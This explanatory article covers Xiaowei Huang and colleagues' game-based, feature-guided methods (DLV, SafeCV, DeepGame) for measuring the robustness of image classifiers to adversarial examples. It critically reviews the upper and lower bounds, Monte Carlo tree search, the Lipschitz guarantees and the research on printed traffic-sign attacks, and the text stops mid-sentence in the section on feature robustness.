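# Xiaowei Huang's game-based and feature-guided approach to neural network robustness

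## Adversarial examples and the safe radius of an image classifier, up to 2017

Game-based, feature-guided robustness testing is a method for measuring how far an image must change before a neural network misclassifies it. Xiaowei Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, developed it with Matthew Wicker, Marta Kwiatkowska, Min Wu and Wenjie Ruan in work that began to appear in 2017. The method treats the search for such a change as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and a second player alters pixels inside it. Search algorithms work out how small the total alteration can be. The method is part of a wider effort to test neural networks before people rely on them in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars.

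An image classifier turns pixel values into a confidence for each possible class. A grey image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values. One from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A final step, the softmax function, converts the outputs to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, like probabilities. The class with the highest number is the classifier's answer.

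An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found them puzzling, because the same networks did well on images they had never seen. They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of networks. Tiny changes to many inputs add up in a linear sum. If 784 inputs carry weights of average size 0.1, shifting each input by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the sum by 0.78.

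### Measuring a change

Four distances are common. L0 is the number of changed values, L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the size of the largest change.

A toy classifier labels a grey image of four pixels "light" when the pixel values add up to 2.4 or more, and "dark" otherwise. An image with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 adds up to 2.0, so the classifier labels it "dark". Here are three ways to alter this image.

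| Altered image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 (second pixel up by 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | light |
| 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5 (every pixel up by 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | light |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 (first up by 0.3, third down by 0.4) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | dark |

The smallest alteration depends on the distance used. Changing one pixel a lot is the smaller alteration under L0, while changing every pixel a little is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. The alteration in the last row has the largest L2 distance of the three, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, but does not change the classifier's answer, because direction matters as well as length. Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. They also count a changed colour pixel once under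 L0, while other researchers count each of its three values, so published L0 figures may not be comparable.

### The maximum safe radius

The maximum safe radius of an image is the distance from it to its nearest adversarial example. For an image x and a network N,

MSR(x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : N(x′) ≠ N(x) }.

The safe radius depends on the image, the network and the choice of distance. For the toy image it is 1 under L0, 0.4 under L1, 0.2 under L2 and 0.1 under L-infinity. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) also defines a targeted version, the distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to a particular wrong class.

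Any adversarial example puts an upper bound on the safe radius. Suppose a search of the toy image finds only the first alteration in the table, at an L2 distance of 0.4. The radius is then at most 0.4, but it could be smaller, and the second alteration does lie closer, at 0.2. Similarly, Wu and colleagues show a traffic sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and, after a change of L2 length 0.88, as "go left or straight". The safe radius of that image is at most 0.88 and may be much smaller.

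A lower bound is a distance within which no adversarial example can exist, so it is a claim about every image in a ball around the original. If pixel values are real numbers, the ball holds infinitely many images. Real image files store only 256 levels per value, which makes the number finite, but there are still about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST size, far too many to check one at a time. A lower bound therefore needs an argument that covers all the images in the ball together. This argument is short for the toy classifier because, unlike a deep network, it is a simple sum. An alteration of L2 length r can raise the sum of four values by at most 2r, and "light" requires a rise of 0.4, so r must be at least 0.2.

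A more general argument uses the confidence margin, which is the gap between the network's confidence in its chosen class and in the next most likely class. It also uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. If the constant for a class is h, moving the image a distance r changes the confidence in that class by at most h × r. Suppose a network gives a road sign 0.70 for "stop" and 0.20 for "yield", a margin of 0.50, and every class has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under L2. At distance r, the confidence in "stop" has fallen by at most 2r and the confidence in any other class has risen by at most 2r, so the margin has shrunk by at most 4r. The margin cannot reach zero before r = 0.125, so a single run of the network rules out every adversarial example closer than that.

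The guarantee depends on the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. If the best available estimate were 20 instead of 2, the guaranteed radius would fall to 0.0125, and an underestimate would make the guarantee false. According to Wu and colleagues, the usual types of network layer all have a Lipschitz constant, but a tight value is hard to estimate.

### Attacks

By 2017, most work tried either to find adversarial examples or to prove their absence. The search methods mostly relied on gradients. A gradient gives, for each input value, how strongly and in which direction the output changes when that value increases slightly. Computing it directly requires access to the network's architecture and weights, known as white-box access.

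In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used these derivatives to build a saliency map, which ranks input values by how much changing them would raise the network's output for the target class and lower its outputs for the others. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters the top-ranked pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until the class changes or the number of altered pixels passes a limit. On MNIST, it produced the chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time and altered an average of 4.02% of the input values, or about 32 of 784.

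Carlini and Wagner treated the attack as an optimisation problem. For an alteration δ they minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f falls to zero or below exactly when the network assigns the altered image to the target class. A good choice for f is the amount by which the strongest other class beats the target, measured just before the softmax step. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still works. Gradient descent then follows the slope downhill. It can get stuck in a local minimum, a dip that is not the lowest, so the attack starts from several random points near the image. L0 has no usable gradient. For that distance the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, until the remaining ones no longer suffice.

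These attacks also showed that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A training technique called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because they were too weak.

### Verifiers

Other researchers sought lower bounds on the safe radius. The leading tool in 2017 was Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), built for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we knew which of these two states each unit was in, the network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could determine whether any input in a region produces a wrong answer. But n units have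 2^n combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Reluplex lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs fail. Often, only about 10% of the units needed splitting. The tests used 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that none exists within 0.025. The safe radius for that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, whereas an attack could have established only the upper bound.

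Verification was slow even at this size. One robustness proof took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, and checks of some other properties exceeded the time limit. The implementation also used floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors left a small gap in the guarantee. These limits date from 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and other verifiers have also advanced since then.

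### DLV

Huang's first verifier, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), used a different approach to handle larger networks. Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, all at Oxford, presented it in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at the same 2017 conference as Reluplex.

DLV replaces the infinite region around an image with a finite set of points. The user chooses a region and a family of manipulations that each raise or lower selected values by a fixed step. DLV applies these steps in every order until it leaves the region, checking the class at each point. If the steps are small enough that the class cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, an exhaustive search that finds no change proves the region safe. Huang and colleagues concede that computing such steps is impractical, so DLV refines the steps layer by layer through the network. At each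 layer, it selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average and uses a constraint solver to find a region and steps that refine those of the previous layer.

A small network that classifies points as above or below a curve shows why it helps to search the hidden layers. DLV took the point (3.59, 1.11) and tried its eight neighbours at a step of 1.0. All had the same class, although the region contained points of the other class. DLV then chose two neurons in the first hidden layer and took finer steps there. One of these steps, mapped back to the input, gave a point of the other class.

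DLV ran on networks far too large for Reluplex, including VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. Its verdicts on them were narrow. For example, it reported one street sign safe for changes to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 neurons in the second layer, under 1% of them. Katz and colleagues made the more basic objection that a "safe" result from DLV holds only if the finite set of points faithfully represents the infinite region. Huang and colleagues answered that digital images are discrete anyway, and doubted that encoding a whole network, as Reluplex does, would scale, since the first layer of their MNIST network alone had 21,632 neurons. Both arguments have merit. DLV could handle networks of realistic size, but its guarantee was conditional and therefore weaker than the one Reluplex gave on networks too small for images.

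DLV also contained early forms of two later ideas. It divided the selected neurons into small groups, or features, and assumed that it could treat each group independently, which turns one problem of size 2^(d₁+…+dₘ) into m problems of sizes 2^d₁, …, 2^dₘ. It could also choose features by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences of moves. On one handwritten 7, this search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 0.14 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.17 for JSMA. With a fixed order of features, DLV did worse than JSMA over 500 MNIST images, with an average distance of 0.27 and a 98% success rate, compared with 0.11 and 99% for JSMA.

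Testers still needed methods that worked without the network's code and trained weights, which DLV and the main attacks used. A tester may have neither, and the weights change whenever the network is retrained on new data. Some black-box methods already existed, but one trained a substitute network on the original's outputs and attacked that, and another searched at random around the image. The search space also needed to be smaller. Huang and colleagues reported that verification time grew exponentially with the number of features and was prohibitive for larger images.

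### The two papers

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced a tool called SafeCV. It finds distinctive spots in an image using SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that involves no neural network, and explores changes around them as a two-player game. The preprint came out in October 2017, and the paper appeared at the TACAS conference in 2018. In a December 2017 talk, *Verification of Deep Learning Systems*, Huang (2017) presented SafeCV alongside DLV and listed four obstacles to verification: infinitely many points, high dimension, strong non-linearity, and the need for proof as well as heuristic search.

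The experiments in the 2018 paper computed only upper bounds. Min Wu, Matthew Wicker, Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska added algorithms for lower bounds and a version of the game in which the players compete. Their tool is called DeepGame. They released a preprint in July 2018 and published the paper in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

Huang is the second of three authors on the 2018 paper and the fourth of five on the 2020 paper. He is listed first on DLV, but that list is alphabetical. He and Kwiatkowska are the only authors on all three papers. Wicker, the first author on the 2018 paper, was an undergraduate at the University of Georgia and did the work as a visiting student at Oxford.

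## The 2018 method: image features, a two-player game and tree search

SafeCV treats the network as a black box, submitting altered images and observing only the outputs. Without gradients to show which of an image's thousands of pixels are worth changing, Wicker and colleagues used the image itself as a guide. They reasoned that an image's basic structure must contribute when a visual system mistakes one object for another, so the places that carry this structure are good places to alter.

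### Keypoints and the saliency distribution

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an algorithm by David Lowe, blurs an image by increasing amounts, subtracts neighbouring blurred versions, and looks for pixels that are lighter or darker than everything around them, including in the versions blurred slightly more and slightly less. It then shrinks the image to half its size and repeats. Heavy blurring leaves only large shapes, so SIFT finds spots of many sizes. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the spot appears across scales. SIFT finds largely the same keypoints when someone shifts, rotates or rescales the image.

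Keypoints alone do not cover every pixel. Wicker and colleagues therefore turned each one into a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill of probability centred on the keypoint. A keypoint at (xᵢ, yᵢ) with size sᵢ gives the pixel at (x, y) the density

Gᵢ(x, y) = 1/(2πsᵢ²) · exp(−[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²] / 2sᵢ²).

If the size is 3, a pixel three steps from the centre is 61% as likely as the centre, and a pixel nine steps away is about 1% as likely. Each hill is weighted by its keypoint's share of the total response strength, so two keypoints with responses of 0.06 and 0.02 have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted hills form the saliency distribution, a map of where the search should look first.

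Wicker and colleagues write this combination as a product, although a mixture is a weighted sum. Multiplying Gaussians gives a single peak somewhere among the keypoints, while adding them keeps a peak at each one. Their description of the search fits the sum, since the search draws a keypoint according to the weights and then a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian.

Wicker and colleagues warn against assuming that SIFT and a neural network respond to the same features, so their search starts from the map but gives more weight to keypoints that prove effective. They expect the search to work even from random starting weights, only more slowly, but they did not measure how much time SIFT saves.

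### The game

Each position in the game is an image, starting with the original. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II then picks pixels around it and either raises or lowers their values by a fixed step. The game ends when the network misclassifies the image or the image is further from the original than an allowed distance d. In a targeted game, only one particular wrong class counts as a success.

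In the experiments, Player II used a cruder move, changing one pixel at a time and setting its values to 0 or 1, the ends of the scale. This suits the L0 distance, which does not depend on the size of each change.

The reward is one divided by the distance from the original image. An adversarial example at distance 4 gives a reward of 0.25 and one at distance 10 gives 0.1, so a player who maximises the reward looks for the smallest alteration. The same formula applies to a play that leaves the allowed region without fooling the network. Its distance is greater than the region's radius, d, so its reward is less than 1/d and lower than the reward for any success inside the region.

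Player II can take three roles. As a cooperator, Player II also maximises the reward, and perfect play by both leads to the nearest adversarial example that their moves can reach. As an adversary, Player II minimises the reward and so forces a larger alteration. In the third role, which Wicker and colleagues call "nature", Player II draws pixels from the saliency distribution and picks a direction at random. With perfect play, the distance to the adversarial example under "nature" falls between the distances for the other two roles.

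All the reported experiments used the cooperator, so the game was in effect a single search that made each decision in two steps, choosing first a region and then a pixel. The 2018 paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the network and the step size, a complete search that finds nothing rules out adversarial examples.

### Searching the tree

The possible plays form a tree with the original image at its root and a branch for every move. Wicker and colleagues estimate the size of this tree at roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No computer can examine every play, so SafeCV samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps.

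1. Selection starts at the root and follows the branch with the best score at each node, until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. Expansion adds the moves available at that point as new nodes.
3. Simulation plays on from each new node until the game ends. Player I draws keypoints by response strength, and chance takes the place of Player II.
4. Backpropagation carries the reward back to the root. Every node on the way adds it to a running total and raises its visit count by one.

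The score in the selection step balances success against neglect. For branch j it is

r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where r̄ⱼ is the branch's mean reward, nⱼ the number of visits to it and n the number of visits to its parent. Suppose one branch has a mean reward of 0.5 after 4 visits and another has 0.25 after a single visit, so the parent has 5. The scores are 0.5 + 0.90 = 1.40 and 0.25 + 1.79 = 2.04, and the search takes the less-tried branch although it has paid less so far. If two more visits there also earn 0.25, the scores become 1.49 and 1.39, and the search returns to the better-paying branch.

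Real rewards are much smaller than in this example. Adversarial examples at L0 distances of 10 and 20 give rewards of 0.1 and 0.05. The second term of the score is still 0.96 for a branch that has received 10 of its parent's 100 visits, which far outweighs the 0.05 difference between the rewards. So the search spreads its visits almost evenly for a long time before it favours the better branch.

After a set time, SafeCV commits to the move with the highest mean reward and makes the resulting image the new root. The user can stop it at any point and take the best adversarial example so far. It can also stop by itself after ⌈1/ε⌉ rounds in a row without improvement (20 rounds for ε = 0.05). The search is certain to reach the best answer only once it has expanded the whole tree, so this rule gives no assurance about the unexplored part. In practice, the method gives an upper bound on the safe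 radius. Huang's slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks* accordingly list it as a way to generate test cases, alongside optimisation and concolic testing, which combines actual runs of the network with symbolic analysis.

Wu and colleagues revised the search for the 2020 paper and dropped the chance player. The reward became the distance itself, which cooperating players try to minimise, and the first term of the score became the allowed distance d divided by the branch's mean distance. If d is 40, branches that average 10 and 20 now get 4 and 2 from this term, so the search can tell them apart much sooner. It draws the next branch at random in proportion to the scores. Each node also keeps the best image found below it, so the upper bound at the root never gets worse. Every round starts from the original image, whereas the 2018 search could not undo a move it had committed to.

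### Digits and photographs

The main experiment used two networks, one for MNIST with 600,810 parameters and over 99% accuracy, and one for CIFAR-10 with 1,250,858 parameters. Wicker and colleagues picked 1,000 images at random from each dataset, gave SafeCV one minute per image and counted any wrong classification as a success. They compared the average L0 distance with published figures for two white-box attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack and JSMA (in two variants).

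| Average L0 distance | Carlini and Wagner | SafeCV | JSMA (two variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 14.1 | 17 and 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 9 | 25 and 20 |

On MNIST, SafeCV needed fewer changes than JSMA but about two-thirds more than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to compare because the table gives the Carlini-Wagner figure in pixels and the others in colour values. According to Wicker and colleagues, 5.8 pixels could mean anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 colour values. SafeCV's figure of 9 is within that range, so the table doesn't show which of the two attacks changed fewer values.

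Wicker and colleagues also copied the figures for rival attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper instead of running those attacks on their own networks and images, so the comparison mixes differences between attacks with differences between set-ups. SafeCV did worse when Wu and colleagues later ran the tools under the same conditions. The 2018 figures still show that a search without access to gradients or weights can find small alterations on both datasets.

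For a few images, Wicker and colleagues tracked the search round by round. In fewer than 50 rounds, it made the network classify a handwritten 2 as a 7 and a 6 as a 5 by changing two pixels, and they report confirming that these solutions were optimal. Larger photographs needed more changes. VGG16, the ImageNet classifier that DLV had also tested, classified a great white shark as a tiger shark after 113 changes and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287, both under 1% of the roughly 50,000 pixels in such an image. The plots of the search level off, but this is weak evidence that no smaller alteration exists, because the tree contains 10⁴⁷⁰ plays.

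### Traffic lights

The most striking results came from a network that classifies traffic lights. Nexar, a dashboard-camera company, had published more than 18,000 street images and held a contest to label each one "red", "green" or "no light". Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network, which had scored above 90%. Its input has 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 values.

Across 1,000 images, SafeCV changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 values and took 0.3 seconds per image. One move can change all three values of a pixel, so 4.85 values can amount to fewer than two pixels. In one case, altering a single pixel made the network label a red light "green" with 90% confidence.

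In a second run, Wicker and colleagues aimed only for the answer "green". They left out the images that the network already labelled green, and SafeCV turned all of the remaining 500 green with an average L0 distance of 3.23. The first run's average was higher, at 4.85, even though it accepted any wrong answer and so could have used the same alterations on those 500 images. If it did find changes that small, the other 500 images must have averaged about 6.5 or more, which would mean that green lights were harder to disguise. Otherwise, the first run often missed the smallest change.

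The test exposed a serious weakness in this network but gave little idea of how common it is. The network was small, with three convolutional layers, and far more fragile than the MNIST network. Wicker and colleagues called such cases "somewhat artificial" because a car's controller would also use other sensors. They suggested that the search was fast enough to run on board a vehicle and support real-time decisions, but tested it only on stored images.

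### The dispute over printed images

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that changes made to a digital image usually stop working when a camera views the image from a different place, so they matter less on the road. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one attack on YOLO, a network that locates and labels objects in a scene, 32% of the altered signs lost their effect at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera running. YOLO rarely made a mistake, although it took one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a car would recognise the sign in most frames and could rely on the majority.

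Lu and colleagues' data had weak points. YOLO recognised only 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres, so distance hurt detection with or without an attack. One attack on a separate sign classifier worked better from further away, with 70% of its images losing their effect at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. They tested changes of angle only once, on a small scale, and left open whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

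Wicker and colleagues responded by using SafeCV to change a few pixels in a photograph of traffic lights in Oxford until YOLO misclassified the lights. They then printed the altered image and photographed it from several angles and distances. In the photographs they show, YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens, but it recognised the unaltered version correctly. They attributed this to SIFT, which is insensitive to scale and rotation, and said that their examples defeat the claims of Lu and colleagues.

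That conclusion is too strong. One printed image proves that an alteration can survive some changes of view, but the paper gives no success rate, and Lu and colleagues' claim was about most frames from a moving car. The argument from SIFT is also doubtful. SIFT finds the same spots in a picture at different sizes, but that doesn't mean altered pixels there will still mislead a network after the picture is printed and photographed. Altering a photograph of a traffic light also doesn't show that someone could alter the light itself.

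Later experiments answered the open question more fully. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs built to fool a classifier did not fool the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry made physical signs that did. They optimised a single pattern over many video frames of approaching stop signs, printed three versions and drove past them. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third worked better but had a much more extreme pattern. The stop signs in *ShapeShifter* (2018) also had changes that a person would probably notice. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters and stickers made a detector miss stop signs at varying distances and perspectives.

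Commercial systems are also vulnerable, but to varying degrees. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a production car's perception system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a larger test of commercial systems. Existing attacks could succeed every time against certain functions but did much worse than expected overall, probably in part because many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured an overall success rate of 83.3% in outdoor trials across distances, angles and lighting, but only 47.8% for stop signs at night.

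Adversarial objects can work across many viewing conditions, as Wicker and colleagues argued. But the well-documented ones use conspicuous patterns or altered sign designs, so they offer little evidence that changing a few pixels would still fool a network on a real road.

### Few-pixel attacks since 2018

Black-box attacks that change only a few pixels of a digital image have become much more effective. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews methods since 2019 that choose the pixels by evolutionary search, reinforcement learning or Bayesian search. Many of them still need a large number of queries to the network. *SegPAR* (2026) extends such attacks to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and identifies the limit on queries as a central difficulty.

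Sparse-RS, a widely used black-box method, picks pixels uniformly at random, without a map of features. It gives them random extreme values and keeps a change only if the network's output moves closer to an error. SafeCV, by contrast, learns nothing from a play until it ends. In tests with 10,000 queries per image, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found that a standard CIFAR-10 network stayed correct on only 6.8% of images when Sparse-RS could change five pixels, and on 0.1% when it could change ten. Two networks trained against few-pixel attacks were much more robust, staying correct on 35% and 61% of images even when Sparse-RS could change twenty pixels.

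## The 2020 theory: a grid of test images, a Lipschitz guarantee and lower bounds

Wu and colleagues proposed a way to compute a lower bound on the safe radius, which few-pixel attacks cannot provide. The method checks a finite grid of images and uses Lipschitz constants to extend each check to the infinitely many images in between.

### How a grid can stand for every image

The grid contains every image in the ball whose values each differ from the original's by a whole number of steps of fixed size τ (tau). If an image had only two values, the grid would look like squared paper with the original at a point where two lines cross. For an image of n values, the squares become n-dimensional cubes with sides of length τ.

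Rounding an image to the nearest grid image moves each value by at most τ/2. Under the distance Lk, the total move is at most half the diagonal of a cube, d(k,τ)/2, where

d(k,τ) = (n τᵏ)^(1/k).

This half-diagonal, called the cell radius, is 392τ under L1, 14τ under L2 and τ/2 under L-infinity for an MNIST image, which has 784 values. Balls of this radius around the grid images cover all the images between them. The proof has a small gap at the edge of the region, where an image may round to a grid image just outside, but adding those outer grid images fixes this.

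The network must also behave predictably inside each small ball. Wu and colleagues require every grid image to be a "misclassification aggregator": if the network classifies the grid image correctly, it also classifies every image within the cell radius correctly. Suppose this holds and the nearest adversarial image on the grid is at distance D. The safe radius is then at most D. It is also at least D minus the cell radius, because any adversarial example has a grid image within the cell radius, and the network must misclassify that grid image too. So

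D − d(k,τ)/2 ≤ MSR ≤ D.

The Lipschitz constants determine how small τ must be. Let g be the confidence margin at a grid image, h₁ the constant for its class and h₂ the largest constant among the other classes. The margin shrinks by at most h₁ + h₂ per unit of distance, so it lasts as far as the cell radius if

d(k,τ) ≤ 2g / (h₁ + h₂).

If every grid image in the ball satisfies this condition with its own margin, the main theorem gives the safe radius with an error of at most d(k,τ)/2.

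Suppose a network classifies an MNIST digit with a margin of 0.96 and the two constants add up to 48 under L2. The condition at the original image is then d(2,τ) ≤ 0.04. The diagonal is √784 × τ = 28τ, so τ can be at most about 0.0014, and the error bound is 0.02. Smaller margins at other grid images would require a smaller τ.

Even this step is smaller than the one in image files, which store values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The grid makes the problem finite, but with about 700 levels per value it has some 10^2230 points across the full range of pixel values, more than the 10^1888 possible image files.

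### Two errors in the 2018 version

Wicker and colleagues had already used a grid argument in the 2018 paper. They placed an L1 ball of radius τ/2 around each grid image and argued that the whole region is safe if these balls contain no undetected errors, but the balls do not cover the region. The centre of a square with sides of length τ is τ/2 from each corner along both axes, so its L1 distance from every corner is τ, twice the radius of the balls. A network could misclassify a small patch around the centre and still meet the theorem's conditions.

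The uncovered part grows quickly with the number of pixels. The balls cover half the area for two pixels, a sixth of the volume for three, and 1/n! of the volume for n pixels. For MNIST, they cover about one part in 10^1930. Wicker and colleagues remark that another distance could replace L1 if its balls cover the region. L-infinity balls of radius τ/2 would cover it, but their theorem uses L1.

Their limit on the step, τ ≤ 2ℓ/h, fails for a different reason. Here h is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two images in different classes. In a continuous network, the confidences of two images on opposite sides of a class boundary converge as the images move towards each other, so the difference can be as small as we like. Hence ℓ is zero and no positive step is small enough. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images.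 That estimate could be positive, but only because it uses a limited sample, and the proof requires the minimum over all images.

The 2020 paper corrected both errors. Its balls reach the centre of each cube, and it measures the margin separately at each grid image. This margin is positive unless the image lies on a class boundary.

### What the 2020 condition really guarantees

The repaired condition has a less obvious problem under L2. Neighbouring grid images differ by one step in one value, so they are τ apart. The cell radius is √n × τ/2, which is more than τ whenever n is above 4 and is 14τ for MNIST. The small ball around each grid image therefore contains all of that image's neighbours.

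The condition rules out any change of class inside a small ball, so neighbouring grid images must have the same class. From any grid image we can walk back to the original one neighbour at a time, always moving closer and so never leaving the region. The class stays the same at each step, so all the grid images share the original's class, and so do the images between them.

The condition can thus hold only if the region contains no adversarial example. In the MNIST illustration, the theorem is meant to locate the nearest adversarial example to within 0.02, but it does not apply if the region contains one. The same argument works under L1 for more than two values. Under L-infinity, the balls of neighbouring grid images only touch, so neighbours could have different classes, but only if the two classes tie exactly where the balls touch.

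The theorem can still certify safe balls. Inside any ball smaller than the safe radius, the margin stays above zero (unless two classes tie exactly), so a small enough step will satisfy the condition. A tester could certify one ball, enlarge it, reduce the step and repeat, approaching the true radius from below. An adversarial example found by Monte Carlo tree search would give an upper bound on that radius.

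The computation this procedure needs rises steeply near the true radius. The condition requires every grid image to be at least a cell radius away from any change of class, so halving the remaining gap requires roughly halving the grid step. For MNIST, halving the step multiplies the number of grid images in a region by 2^784, or about 10^236.

Later versions keep the condition unchanged. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), repeats it with proofs, and Huang's slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present it as the main theorem. The University of Liverpool's repository entry for the journal paper by Wu and colleagues lists no correction. The thesis also describes d(k,τ) as the distance between neighbouring grid points, but that distance is τ, and d(k,τ) is the diagonal. If neighbours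 were d(k,τ) apart, their balls would only touch, which may explain why the problem went unnoticed.

### Lower bounds from Admissible A*

To compute lower bounds on the safe radius, DeepGame uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It starts from the original image and creates new images by raising or lowering one value at a time by τ, stopping at 0 or 1. It then estimates how far from the original an adversarial example reached through each new image would be, and continues from the image with the lowest estimate. For an altered image x′, the estimate is

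‖x′ − x‖ + g(x′) / (h₁ + h₂).

The first term is the distance already travelled from the original x. The second is the heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance. It is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true value, because the margin must first fall to zero and can fall at a rate of at most h₁ + h₂.

At the original image, the distance travelled is zero, so the estimate is the radius that the Lipschitz argument guarantees without any search. In the MNIST illustration, this radius is 0.96/48 = 0.02, and the guarantee holds both on and off the grid.

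Improving on 0.02 by search is much harder. Once A* has checked every grid image up to m steps away and found no adversarial example, any that remain on the grid are at least m + 1 steps away. Wu takes the distance of the images at a given depth as the lower bound, reasoning that they are all equally far from the original. This is correct under L1 if no step undoes another. But under L2, two steps on the same pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives √2 × τ, or about 1.41τ.

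The valid L2 bound after m steps is therefore √(m + 1) × τ, and it covers only grid images. Extending it to the images between them requires subtracting the cell radius of 14τ, even where the grid condition holds. A complete search to a depth of 783 steps would give 28τ − 14τ = 14τ, or 0.02, the same value the heuristic gave at the start.

Adding the two terms of the estimate causes a related problem under L2. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.3 and a different pixel must change by 0.4 before the image changes class. The estimate can be as high as 0.7, but the adversarial example is only √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the original. The heuristic is admissible for the remaining distance, but the sum can overestimate the final distance, so A* may return an adversarial image that is not the nearest on the grid. Under L1, the two distances add up exactly, again provided that no step undoes another.

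### Why the cost is exponential

A complete search is infeasible for images of realistic size. An MNIST image has 784 values, and if each can go up or down, there are 1,568 grid images one step away, about 1.2 million two steps away and about 640 million three steps away.

A grid with L levels for each of n input values has Lⁿ images, so Wu's complexity theorem gives a running time that is polynomial in the ratio of the ball's radius to τ but exponential in the number of input values. The running time soon becomes impractical for larger images, though a finer step may be feasible on a small one.

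Dividing the image into features does not avoid this computation. When the players cooperate, they can combine changes from any number of features, so a lower bound on the safe radius must account for all the combinations. Searching a single feature of 20 pixels would take far less computation, but the result would cover only changes confined to those pixels.

### Feature robustness and the competitive game

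When the changes are confined to one feature, the question becomes which parts of an image are hardest to exploit. The 2020 method divides the image into features so that each pixel belongs to exactly one. Wu's thesis illustrates three ways to form them: ranking pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output, using SIFT, and clustering similar pixels. Huang says a uniform division also works.

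Feature robustness is the distance needed to fool the network when an opponent chooses which features may change. Player II still looks for the smallest alteration, but Player I now resists by choosing features where a small alteration does not work. For an image x, the value is

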